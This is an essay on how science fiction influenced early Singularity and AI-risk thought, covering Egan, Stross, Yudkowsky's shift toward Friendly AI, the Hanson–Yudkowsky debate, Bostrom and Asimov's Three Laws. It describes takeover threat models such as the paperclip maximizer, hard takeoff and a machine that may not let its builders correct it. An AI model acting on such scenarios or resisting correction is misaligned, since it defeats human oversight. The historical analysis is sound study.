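Orion's Arm is a shared fictional world that volunteers have been building online since 2000. Anders Sandberg, from the Extropians list, was one of its founders. It is set about ten thousand years in the future, and its contributors sort minds by "toposophic" level, a term from Stanislaw Lem's *Golem XIV*, in which a supercomputer lectures humanity on kinds of intelligence above its own. Ordinary humans are below the first level. Archailects, minds spread across star systems, are at the sixth, and lesser beings treat them as gods. A mind can't understand the levels above its own without rising to them, which may change it beyond recognition or destroy it.

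Ranking minds by level is practical for writers who have never met, because a contributor who introduces a mind of the third level knows roughly what it can do and whom it can outwit. Vinge's Zones solved a similar problem with geography. But Vinge had suggested only that there might be one threshold beyond which people could not follow. Orion's Arm extends that guess into a scale of six, though no one has evidence of even the first. The scale is harmless in a game or a story, but it is a mistake to assume in an argument about real machines that intelligence comes in steps of this kind.

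### What Egan accepted

Egan, who has a degree in mathematics and worked as a programmer, went further than almost anyone in imagining life as software. In *Permutation City* (1994), people have only just learned to copy their minds into computers, and many copies find waking up as software traumatic. *Diaspora* begins about a thousand years from now. Egan told Farr (1997), in *Piffle interview*, that most of civilisation has moved inside computers by then, and the novel's characters worry about a disaster in the stars rather than about being "only software".

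Egan meant the premise seriously. He believed that minds arise from natural processes like everything else, and told O'Keeffe (1998) he was fairly sure that conscious software would exist in his lifetime. He feared that people might create it without noticing and make it suffer. Copying a particular person would be much harder. A scanner would have to find trillions of connections between billions of neurons, measure the strength of each connection, and perhaps also record which genes were active in every cell. He admitted that *Permutation City* "glossed over the difficulties", and thought the scanning technology might take fifty years longer to develop than the computers.

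### What Egan rejected

Egan told Blackford (2009) that all science fiction writers gloss over how their technology would work, because they are choosing what suits the story. He thought many transhumanists had forgotten this and assumed that any desirable idea was practical, and perhaps coming soon, if it did not obviously break the laws of physics. He called such an idea "SF-grade".

One transhumanist had emailed Egan to say that it was criminal for any intelligent person not to be working on uploading, since it would solve every significant human problem. In the transhumanist's view, those who failed to hasten it would have the blood of the dead on their hands. Egan favoured universal immortality himself, but he called this attitude "stupendously naive". He thought that even if uploading became cheap within ten years, the upheaval could cause more bloodshed than an ordinary century.

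Egan was just as scathing about the plan to build a benign superintelligence before somebody built a hostile one. Both would start from a "seed AI", a program that could rewrite itself and so get better at rewriting itself. Egan agreed that this broke no law of physics or logic and that Vinge had made enjoyable fiction from it, but he objected to people who were convinced it was overwhelmingly likely. His objection is fair to raise against Yudkowsky, who was confident in 1998 that he could do it himself within five years, but it has much less force against someone who puts the chance at one in ten and still worries.

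Egan also had a reason to doubt that any mind would be beyond human understanding. Given enough time and memory, a computer that can perform a few basic operations can carry out any calculation that another computer can. His 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that the same was true of minds. Aliens with a billion-year head start might think faster and know more, but with patience and "a very large notebook" people could understand whatever they had to say. Damien Sullivan had said something similar on the Extropians list in 1998.

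Blackford posted the passage on his blog, and the readers who replied to *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) were mostly unpersuaded. One pointed out that the chess program Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger than Chessmaster on the same hardware. Under the usual rating formula, the stronger side would be expected to score about 91 per cent of the points. Another reader said that earthworms also have neurons. A third thought that understanding a complex relationship requires holding many parts of it in mind at once, so a notebook might not be enough.

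The chess programs are a better counterexample than the earthworm, because Egan was talking about beings that have mastered abstract reasoning, and worms have not. A weak player may understand every winning move once somebody explains it and still lose the next game. Egan made an exception in his own example for "responding to external events in real time", and that exception covers most of what people fear from superintelligence. If a machine thought a million times faster than a person, someone reading along at human speed would need more than 2,700 years to follow one day of its thinking. Participants on LessWrong argued in 2011 that fast minds which could also copy themselves might cause an intelligence explosion even if none of them had a thought beyond human comprehension. Egan's argument therefore counts against Vinge's opaque wall and the levels of Orion's Arm, but not against Good's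 intelligence explosion.

### *Zendegi* and the quarrel over small probabilities

Egan put the dispute into *Zendegi* (2010), a novel about brain mapping and virtual reality set mostly in Iran. Nate Caplan runs up to a researcher, tells her that his IQ is 160 and offers her half a million dollars to be the first person she uploads. He says she can reach him through his blog, Overpowering Falsehood. Elsewhere in the novel, the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project plans to start an intelligence explosion that will produce something godlike within weeks or perhaps hours. A billionaire hoping for immortality leaves the project his fortune, and after his death it spends five billion dollars on salaries and verbiage.

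Egan's targets recognised themselves in the novel. The LessWrong post *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* identified the blog as Overcoming Bias and linked the project to Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, his term for a superintelligence designed to have, and keep, goals that are good for people. It also quoted a reviewer who found the satire rather feeble because Egan was too nice to be nasty and not a good enough mimic to mock. It noted the irony that Yudkowsky, whose ideas Egan was mocking, had called *Permutation City* the best science fiction book ever written and had said that *Diaspora* "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity".

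The satire proves little as an argument, because Egan himself decided that the project would fail. It works better as a warning about incentives. A charity that promises its donors immortality can raise a lot of money long before anyone can check its claims.

The quarrel became more precise in 2011, after the mathematical physicist John Baez interviewed Yudkowsky. *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* quotes Yudkowsky's argument about environmental work, that even a good chance of keeping 95 per cent of the world's species through the century, where 80 per cent would otherwise survive, is almost impossible to trade off against tiny probabilities of securing a future for intelligent life. The argument depends on multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. If, for illustration, the extra species are worth one unit and the long future a trillion, a one-in-a-billion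 chance of saving that future is worth a thousand units, far more than saving the species for certain.

A commenter on Baez's blog, apparently Egan, replied that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were contriving probabilities to make their own projects come out ahead. The illustration shows how much the result depends on the chosen probability. If the chance were a million times smaller, which nobody could refute by observation, the long future would be worth only a thousandth of a unit. Baez agreed that multiplying a huge value by a tiny probability is an unstable way to make decisions.

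Some commenters on LessWrong denied that the probability was tiny. One argued that people will keep trying to build AI, and that a small chance every year adds up. At 1 per cent a year, the chance over a century is about 63 per cent, if the years are independent. This is a much better answer than the trillion units, because it addresses how likely the event is rather than how enormous the stakes are. Egan granted that the case against Yudkowsky also rested on intuition, but he saw no reason why the rest of the world should have to either follow Yudkowsky or prove him wrong.

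Some of Egan's readers later accepted part of his criticism. Years afterwards, he returned to the subject in a story, "Death and the Gorgon". The LessWrong review *Comment on “Death and the Gorgon”* disputed details of the satire but agreed that the subculture deserved it for faults including hubris and deception.

### Stross changes sides, or says he never took one

Readers of *Accelerando* kept writing to Stross assuming he was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot", and in June 2011 he answered them in the essay *Three arguments against the singularity*. He argued that people want machines that serve them, so designers will build AI that treats its owner's needs as its own and has no self to put first. He thought such a machine was no more likely to bootstrap itself to higher intelligence than your right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride away. He considered uploading "not obviously impossible"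 but expected fierce theological arguments over it. His third argument concerned the idea that we already live in a simulation. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes his conclusion that there will be no hard or slow takeoff, only "increasingly solicitous machines".

Stross's argument about AI depends on what every developer chooses to build, and it fails if even one wants a more independent machine. A machine also doesn't need selfish motives to improve itself. One concerned only with its owner's needs may still find that it could meet them better by being smarter. Stross conceded that he couldn't prove there would be no Singularity.

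Stross was still part of the Extropians' conversation, though. His essay arguing against the Singularity linked to "The Betterness Explosion", a post by Hanson, a veteran of the list, that questions the idea of runaway self-improvement. Hanson noted the link with pleasure in *Stross on Singularity*. Stross had earlier drawn on a different veteran of the list to imagine the Singularity in "Lobsters".

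He also denies that he ever endorsed it, pointing out that humanity is extinct by the end of *Accelerando*, surviving only as simulations or memories in something "arguably not alive". The plot supports him, but so much of the book is fun that readers understandably missed this.

In November 2023 Stross extended the complaint to technology billionaires who try to build the science fiction they grew up on. In a passage that Willison quotes, he says that they read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". Stross wrote that science fiction writers are entertainers, not futurists, and that they use the "Torment Nexus", a stock joke for an invention that a novelist meant as a warning, because it makes a good setting. He named Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had renamed itself Meta after the "metaverse", a word from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992). The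 name shows that the novel reached the company, but it is much harder to say whether Zuckerberg would have spent billions on virtual reality without it.

A writer's regret is evidence about what the writer meant, but it doesn't bear on whether the forecasts are true. Whether a machine can design a better machine doesn't depend on Stross's dislike of his fans or on their enthusiasm. Fiction could still change what people build, because rich readers who treat a novel as a plan may bring part of it about. A forecast can then come true partly because people liked the story.

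### Counting one source several times

Someone who followed the subject in 2005 might have met the Singularity on a mailing list, in *The Spike*, and on Yudkowsky's website, and then again in *Accelerando*. All four sources were influenced by Vinge, directly or indirectly, so they had not reached the same conclusion independently. Broderick built *The Spike* around Vinge's idea and said that the Singularity "did come out of a science fiction writer's head". Vinge's commentary had converted Yudkowsky, and Stross drew on the circle that Vinge had inspired and had Broderick read his drafts.

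Suppose a reader gives the Singularity a 10 per cent chance, or odds of one to nine, and that a competent person's endorsement ought to triple those odds. One endorsement raises the chance to 25 per cent, and a second, independent one raises it to 50 per cent. If the second person got the idea from the first and added nothing, the chance should stay at 25 per cent, and a reader who counted both endorsements would put it twice as high as it should be. Real cases fall somewhere in between. Broderick, for example, examined the idea and might have rejected it, so his endorsement adds some evidence.

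Agreement between novels deserves even less weight, because a novelist can use an idea without believing it. Broderick (2012) observed that for Vinge, Michael Swanwick, Iain M. Banks, Stross and other writers, the Singularity usually begins with artificial intelligence. This describes a literary tradition, not four independent forecasts, and Stross had published arguments against the Singularity a year earlier. A reviewer at Fourmilab called the scenario of Stross's *Accelerando* essentially Ray Kurzweil's, and someone who read both writers could easily take the resemblance as support for both.

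It is unclear how many people made this mistake. Clemmensen could name the books that had given him the idea. Cahoon believed he had thought of it alone, but people can absorb an idea from stories and forget where it came from. This is less of a problem with dissenters, because someone who has read the same books and disagrees is clearly not just repeating them. Egan knew Vinge's fiction and agreed that minds could be software, but he still thought the runaway was far from certain.

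## How the Singularity Institute came to treat AI as a danger

Yudkowsky never shared Egan's doubts about the runaway, but between 1996 and 2002 he reversed his view of what it would mean for people. On 18 November 1996, when he was seventeen, he told the Extropians about two new web pages that he thought would interest everybody on Earth (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*). The first, "Staring into the Singularity", offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

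The other page was about making people cleverer through brain surgery. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) argued that if a simple change could greatly improve the brain without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. Any simple boost must therefore have a drawback, though a person might accept drawbacks that natural selection would not favor. He took the name from Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", in which an operation makes a mouse and a man brilliant for a short time, but the argument came from evolutionary theory. He called his website The Low Beyond, after the lower part of the region in *A Fire Upon the Deep* where machines can begin to outdo human minds.

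### Reasons to hurry

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that the Singularitarian movement grew out of transhumanist anarcho-capitalism, which grew out of libertarian science fiction, which grew out of science and engineering. He added that an intellectual heritage isn't an argument, and gave reasons that did not depend on any novel.

About 150,000 people die every day, and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence could prevent these deaths. He also expected that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and he preferred a superintelligence because it could have a conscience. The superweapon he feared most was nanotechnology, machinery that assembles things atom by atom. He thought bans would only push the research to rogue states and terrorists.

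The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the case for speed depended on his assumption that extra time would not make a superintelligence much safer. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay, a little under 1 per cent of the world's population in 2000. If a year of extra work cut the risk of human extinction by more than one percentage point, the delay would save more of the people then alive than would die during it.

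Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, turned the case for speed into a schedule. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, to get ahead of nanotechnology. Volunteers would write the core of the system as open-source software. Companies would adopt it to help programmers find mistakes, and the industry that grew up around it would pay for improvements. A non-profit would then fund the final project and rent a supercomputer for what he called the Last Program. The long record of failure in AI didn't discourage him, because he thought only one earlier program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, even counted as an attempt to build a mind. (Eurisko devised and revised its own rules of thumb.)

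Much of the plan was about publicity. Yudkowsky expected opposition from people who had "learned their reflex reactions from watching Star Trek", and he used his shock levels to decide how much to tell each audience. If American law got in the way, the project could move to Australia or even China. After he and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he marked most of this as obsolete because a small private team would now write the seed AI. In a 2008 post, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he said he had formed all his strategies up to 2000 without considering Friendly AI.

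### He already knew it might kill everyone

In the same post, Yudkowsky described his old assumption as the belief that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous, but this doesn't quite fit what he wrote at the time. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, written on 7 September 1998 during Hanson's debate on the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1998) said he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He was willing to accept the death of the entire human race, and said his dedication would hardly change if the probabilities of the various outcomes moved anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent. In the *Principles* he called the fatal outcome a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and thought that all of humanity might still share it as a goal.

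So he had seen by 1998 that a superintelligence might destroy humanity, but he did not think this would show that anyone had made a mistake. He reconstructed his reasoning in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another post from 2008, whose title he took from one of E. E. Smith's space operas. It ran roughly as follows:

1. Either something is objectively worth doing, or nothing is.
2. If nothing is, every outcome has the same value, so this possibility cannot affect any decision.
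3. People should therefore act as if something is worth doing.
4. Philosophers have failed for 2,500 years to find out what it is, so people should build a superintelligence that can.
5. If the superintelligence wipes out humanity, either that was the right thing to do or nothing was right, and neither case counts against building it.

The arithmetic in the second step is sound. If *p* is the chance that something is worth doing and *D* is the advantage of building the machine in that case, the expected advantage is *pD* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pD*. For any *p* above zero, however small, *D* alone determines whether the result is positive or negative.

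The argument fails at the fifth step, which assumes that any mind clever enough to discover what is right would feel bound to do it, and that people's wishes don't matter unless some universal standard supports them. In 2008 Yudkowsky identified the first assumption as his error. He had confused what people mean by "right" with an argument that would compel every possible mind.

These ideas did not require science fiction. Good had suggested in 1982 that people might build a superintelligent machine first and then ask it to work out ethics. Moravec had argued in 1988 for hurrying to build AI, despite its danger, so that it could help with other dangers.

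### Friendly AI as a fallback

In 2000, a doubt changed Yudkowsky's research. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalled wondering whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. By his own theory, this preference didn't matter. But Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, would presumably rather live, and Yudkowsky thought a donor should get what he believed he was paying for. He began to work out how to give an AI a fallback morality in case it didn't find one itself.

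In 2001 the institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, in which Yudkowsky argued that selfishness and rebellion against authority evolved in social animals, so an AI would not have them unless somebody put them there. He included an interlude on film clichés about AIs. In his design, the AI has friendliness as its highest goal and values everything else, including its own survival, only as a means to that goal. It also treats its programmers' statements about friendliness as possibly mistaken evidence of what they meant, so it has a reason to accept correction.

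A machine with no human urge to rebel or wish for power may still do terrible things if its programmers describe its goal badly, so removing that urge makes the problem look easier than it is. Yudkowsky's plans changed very little. He later said that in 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan and meant to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money. He blamed this on changing his mind slowly. He had admitted first a 10 per cent chance that he was wrong, then 20 per cent, and no single step was large enough to make him rethink the project.

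### The unfinished story

Fiction did help with the next step. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky made "an embarrassing confession" that a science fiction story he was trying to write had finally freed him from picturing AI as an improved human mind. The story involved something like an Outcome Pump, a physical effect that makes a chosen outcome happen without any thought or understanding of what people want. He came to see an AI similarly, as a process that takes in information, predicts the results of possible actions and chooses whichever best serves its goal. An AI with a different goal would steer the future toward a different outcome just as effectively.

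*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a later document from the year of the institute's "3 Laws Unsafe" campaign, supports this account. In it, Yudkowsky said he was still using the term "Artificial Intelligence", but that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. The story worked as a thought experiment. Its events were not evidence about real machines, but writing it forced him to say how something could pursue a goal without having a mind.

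In late 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky looked again at his designs from 1997 and saw what they would have done if anyone had managed to build them. He wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that this was when "my childhood technophilia finally broke". He had always known that he could die in an accident, but had felt that the future itself was safe. Now he saw that people could follow the rules of science, have good intentions, run the best project available and still destroy everything. He decided he had to stop and admit he wasn't ready to write the code.

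Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented on the post. He thought that making an AI friendly would take longer than building one, so anyone who tried to solve friendliness first would probably lose the race. Without a concrete design to work from, they would probably also miss something important. Another commenter replied that there was no point in getting there faster unless you knew the outcome would be good. Legg's objection is serious, because a perfect theory is no use if somebody else has already built the machine, but it gives no reason to think that machine would be safe.

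Another reader noticed that Yudkowsky freely admitted his failures but still wrote as if he had never had any. His early overconfidence is a good reason to be wary of his later estimates. The critic who argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people deferred to him too much later said they would either drop the overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly. In any case, readers can check Yudkowsky's arguments without deferring to him.

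### Whether a different novel would have helped

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky named *A Step Farther Out* as a major influence on him at age nine. In this book of essays, the science fiction author Jerry Pournelle answered people who expected famine and exhausted resources. Yudkowsky grew up dividing the world into those who built things and those who wanted to regulate them out of existence. When he noticed in 1997 or 1998 that nanotechnology could end human life, he treated this only as another reason to hurry with AI.

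Yudkowsky refused to blame Pournelle or science fiction for his mistakes. Pournelle had often said that in space, someone who seals a pressure suit carelessly will die. As a boy, Yudkowsky hadn't thought the warning important because it applied to minor characters, and the hero didn't usually die halfway through the story. That partly undermines his defence of science fiction, because readers of adventure stories learn who tends to survive as well as what the author says about danger. But his attitude also had sources outside books. In another post he described how his parents kept telling him that experience mattered more than intelligence, which pushed him to value intelligence above everything.

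Wei Dai, who had been on the same mailing lists as Yudkowsky, later wondered whether Yudkowsky would have invented Friendly AI several years earlier if he had first encountered the Singularity not in *True Names* but in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which features a hostile Power. The suggestion is reasonable, since a person's first encounter with an idea can shape how they read everything afterwards.

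The dates count against the idea that *A Fire Upon the Deep* persuaded Yudkowsky that AI was dangerous, though. He had named his website after the novel by February 1999, and he was still arguing for speed a year later. In the *Principles* he wrote that it "flashes future shock, but True Names carries the deep magic". He had read about a murderous superintelligence and still believed that real ones would be ethical. We can't know whether reading the books in the other order would have made a difference, but reading the warning was clearly not enough to change his mind.

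### The argument of the 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky wrote "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" in about 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The book came out in 2008 and also included Yudkowsky's chapter on cognitive biases. Most of the other contributors wrote about familiar dangers such as nuclear war and asteroids, so he had to explain the danger from AI to readers who had never been on a transhumanist mailing list.

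He began with the range of possible minds. All humans have brains built to roughly the same plan, because sexual reproduction constantly mixes their genes and complicated organs work only if nearly everyone has the genes for all the parts. "Artificial intelligence" covers all the possible minds outside that small group. Two AIs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

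People expect other minds to resemble their own. They understand one another by imagining what they would do in the other's place, a method that works badly with minds that aren't human. Yudkowsky's example was the covers of old science fiction magazines, where a monster from another planet carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist assumed that an alien would also find her attractive, but attractiveness depends on the observer's brain. In the same way, people assume that a powerful machine must be either grateful to its makers or resentful of them.

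He also separated what a machine could do from what it would want to do. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that doesn't mean it would. The danger is that a machine indifferent to people might find another use for their atoms. He had written about spare atoms ten years earlier, when he was prepared to accept the loss he was now trying to prevent.

A well-meaning programmer could still get the goal wrong. Yudkowsky distinguished philosophical failure, such as building an AI to impose communism because you wrongly think it will make people happy, from technical failure, where the machine doesn't do what you intended. He illustrated technical failure with a story, which may be a legend, about researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did well in their tests, but it had learned to recognise the weather, because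 the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. Similarly, an AI that had learned to value human smiles might fill the solar system with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

Eliezer Yudkowsky based his account of how fast AI might improve on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, and added a comparison with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each atom that split there caused, on average, about 1.0006 more to split. At that rate the reaction doubles about every 1,155 rounds, while at 0.9994 it would halve about as often and die out. An AI might likewise make slow progress for years and then take off once each improvement leads to slightly more than one further improvement. Yudkowsky also warned that people exaggerate the distance between a dull person and Einstein. The two are close together on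 a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, so a machine could pass through the whole human range very quickly.

If a machine's capability could jump suddenly, its builders may get no second attempt, because a machine far more capable than they are may not let them correct it. They therefore need to have a solution ready before the jump. Yudkowsky argued that it would be reckless to rely on a gradual increase, though he did not claim to know that the jump would be sudden.

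| Step in the chapter | Main support | Earlier example in fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Possible minds vary far more than human ones | Evolutionary biology | Stanislaw Lem's *Solaris* (1961), in which scientists fail to understand a living ocean |
| People wrongly expect machines to have human motives | Psychology and evolutionary theory | Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which robots smother human life out of duty, without malice |
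| A self-improving AI might leap ahead suddenly | Good's argument, with comparisons to a reactor and to human evolution | John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) |
| The builders must solve the problem in advance | The risk of getting only one attempt; in 1959 Good had also stressed giving machines the right aim | Asimov's robots, whose makers build in the Three Laws |

Every step in Yudkowsky's argument has a precedent in fiction, but he didn't need to borrow any of them, and his discussion of motives uses stories mainly as examples of the mistake of assuming machines would have human motives. The evolutionary argument about motives is the strongest part of the chapter, because it explains where greed and resentment come from and why a machine might lack both. The argument from the range of possible minds is weaker, because engineers modify designs that already work rather than picking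 minds at random, and developers now train the leading AI systems on huge amounts of human writing. This may make such systems much more like people than Yudkowsky expected, though a machine can talk like a person without having human motives.

The step about speed has the least support. The reactor example shows what happens above a threshold, but not whether AI research has one. Yudkowsky later wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally. He said the key issue was the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself.

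### What the group contributed

By 2008 Yudkowsky had completely changed his judgement of the danger, but much of his picture of superintelligence dated from his years of enthusiasm. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he defined success as the existence of at least one transhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. In the *Principles*, he compared the forces involved to "a tidal wave washing across a pond" and wondered whether the change might be over in milliseconds. Both documents therefore contain the single decisive superintelligence and the hard takeoff that he later warned about.

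Yudkowsky's sense of the stakes is just as old, since he had hoped for growth without end for every human being. His early essay *Singularity Fun Theory* seriously asked whether immortals would have to alter their own minds to avoid boredom, and mentioned a character in Egan's *Permutation City* who becomes happy to carve table legs for a thousand years. Someone who imagined the future on that scale would naturally see a failed AI project as the loss of that whole future, as well as the death of everyone alive. Science fiction and the mailing lists had made such thoughts ordinary in this group, though not among most computer scientists.

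The group also affected where the work appeared. Horgan noted in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that Yudkowsky never attended college. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that the ideologies of the 1950s had crippled academic AI, and he doubted that approaching the field was worth the controversy. He could reach readers through the mailing lists without peer review, and the institute paid him a salary even though he had no degree. LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* outlines an article for the journal *Minds and Machines* that members planned to assemble largely from his blog posts. The arguments had therefore been public for some time before anyone tried to put them in a form that academics would read.

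The original culture's openness did not last. In 2001 Yudkowsky still associated openness with the good side and secrecy with the bad. In his later interview with Horgan, he imagined researchers working together on an island so that they could make progress without publishing results that would hasten the end of the world.

### Hanson's economy of uploads

The lists and what their members read probably did not produce this picture on their own, since Hanson, another long-standing member, did not share it. In "If Uploads Come First", which *Extropy* published in 1994, he applied labour economics to an idea as strange as anything in Vinge. If software can copy a skilled worker cheaply, the supply of workers grows until wages fall close to the cost of running one more copy. The result is a crowded, fast-growing economy with property, trade and competition, and no single mind in charge.

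In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on Overcoming Bias. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that claims its tools are so good at improving one another that it will soon dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky replied that the company would need something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains. Hanson pointed to a real attempt by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s built tools such as the mouse partly to help his team build better tools. The team never gained the kind of dominance UberTool promised. Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because the tools never improved the brains of the people using them.

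Hanson relied on the history of economic growth. By his rough figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, so the growth rate rose by a factor of about 280 and then about 60. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But both earlier changes spread across many people and places, and Hanson expected the next one to do the same, because innovations leak and firms buy what they can't invent.

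Yudkowsky argued from the evolution of the brain. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and evolved by the same slow process, but humans have been to the Moon. He concluded that a modest improvement in design can have enormous effects. Hanson answered that humans had pulled ahead through culture, by sharing what they learned across the whole species, and not through the work of one individual. Towards the end of the exchange, he thought they disagreed mainly about how much depends on a few deep insights into the design of a mind and how much on a vast stock of detailed knowledge that no single team could gather.

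We can't tell from two examples of accelerating growth whether a third will follow the same pattern, or from one species with language what a machine will do when it rewrites itself. Hanson and Yudkowsky had each relied on the evidence he knew best. Hanson had read Vinge as closely as Yudkowsky had, and had organised the debate on him, so their different training explains their disagreement better than their reading does.

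### Bostrom and Goertzel

Bostrom's framing was much closer to Yudkowsky's, although Bostrom worked in universities and published in journals. He introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a superintelligence or a world government. In a 2003 paper he described an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Since an academic shared the focus on one decisive machine, the non-profit and the mailing lists can't have been the only reason for it. But Bostrom had been on the Extropians list, so his agreement is not independent support.

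Academic work did make some of the reasoning more exact. In "Astronomical Waste", also from 2003, Bostrom considered how many lives the universe could hold and how many are lost with every moment that people delay settling it. He showed that on these assumptions safety still matters far more than speed, because the resources will last for billions of years, while extinction is permanent. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The hopes for a future in space that had made Yudkowsky hurry could therefore justify a very long delay if it reduced that risk.

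Bostrom also treated AI as one of several threats to human survival, along with nuclear war, engineered diseases and nanotechnology. The danger from very capable machines is only part of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter he wrote with Yudkowsky. The chapter begins with ethical issues that might arise in the near future, and it also covers when an AI would itself have moral status.

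Ben Goertzel read the same fiction, posted to SL4 and for a time was the institute's director of research, but he wanted to build AI soon. He hoped to teach an early system in a virtual world, somewhat as people raise a child, and watch how its values developed. In 2010 he wrote a post about what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that an advanced AI would almost surely destroy humanity unless somebody had first proved it friendly. He agreed that the danger was real but thought "almost surely" was unjustified. He argued that people would design and teach an AI rather than pick it at random from all possible minds, and he expected early systems to improve slowly enough for researchers to learn from them.

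Goertzel's hope depends on a gradual start, because his method of watching and correcting the machine is little use if it changes overnight. He also complained that he couldn't find the full argument for the Scary Idea written out. The 2008 chapter contained most of the steps but argued only that disaster was possible and that people should prepare for it. The stronger claim was scattered over years of blog posts and conversations, so even Goertzel, a former director of research at the institute, had to piece it together before he could disagree with it.

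## Asimov's Three Laws in the debate over machine ethics

Far more people knew a rival to the Singularity Institute's approach, and it took up only three sentences. Isaac Asimov made the robots in his stories follow Three Laws of Robotics, which he first stated together in "Runaround" (1942). They amount to this:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
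2. A robot must obey human orders, unless that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

The laws are ranked to settle conflicts between them, so a robot must refuse an order to hurt someone but obey an order that will destroy it.

According to the encyclopedia article *Three Laws of Robotics*, Asimov traced the laws to a conversation with his editor, John W. Campbell, on 23 December 1940. Campbell claimed that Asimov already had them in mind and only needed to put them into words. Part of the idea had already appeared in a 1940 story by Otto Binder, a writer Asimov had met in 1939. In that story, the robot hero thinks that a robot must never kill a human of his own free will.

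Asimov used the laws mainly to set puzzles. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), a murderer gets around the First Law by dividing the job between robots. One puts poison on an arrow without knowing it is poison, and another hands the arrow to a boy without knowing it is poisoned. Christoph Bartneck discusses this passage in HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021) and says that nobody can accuse Asimov of not knowing the limits of his own laws.

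Asimov nevertheless expected engineers to build the laws into real robots. Lee McCauley's *The 3 Laws of Robotics* (University of Memphis) explains that Asimov thought the laws only spelled out the safety measures in any human tool. A tool should be safe to use, should do its job as long as that is safe, and should last unless safety or the job requires its destruction. An electrical fuse, for example, burns out to protect the house. But the designer of a fuse decides in advance what counts as danger, while Asimov's robots have to work it out for themselves.

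### Why the robot in "Runaround" goes in circles

In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium. The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* recounts that a toxic gas near the selenium could destroy him. When he retreats to save himself, the threat fades and he feels obliged to go back. The men had given the order casually, and Speedy's makers had strengthened his self-preservation because he was expensive, so his drives to obey and to protect himself balance, and he circles the selenium.

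A toy model, purely for illustration, shows how this works. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the selenium with a constant strength *O*, and the danger pushes him away with strength *k*/*r*, where *r* is his distance from it and *k* is the strength of his self-preservation. He stops approaching where the two are equal:

*k*/*r* = *O*, so *r* = *k*/*O*

With *O* = 2 and *k* = 10, he stops approaching at a distance of 5. At a distance of 4, the push is 2.5, which is more than the pull, so he backs away. At 10, the push is only 1, so he moves closer. The balance fixes only his distance, so he can circle. An order twice as strong would bring him in to 2.5, and doubling *k* would drive him out to 10.

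This deadlock arises because the strength of each law in the story depends on the circumstances, so a strong case of the Third Law can offset a weak case of the Second. If the laws were strictly ranked, Speedy would obey the order at any distance and walk into the gas. One of the men finally breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger. The First Law outweighs the other two, so Speedy comes to save him.

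Anyone who gives a machine several goals must choose between ranking them strictly and weighting them. Under a strict ranking, a careless order can wreck an expensive machine for almost no benefit. A machine with weighted goals may get stuck, and if preventing harm to people also has only a limited weight, a forceful enough order could outweigh a small injury.

### The 3 Laws Unsafe campaign

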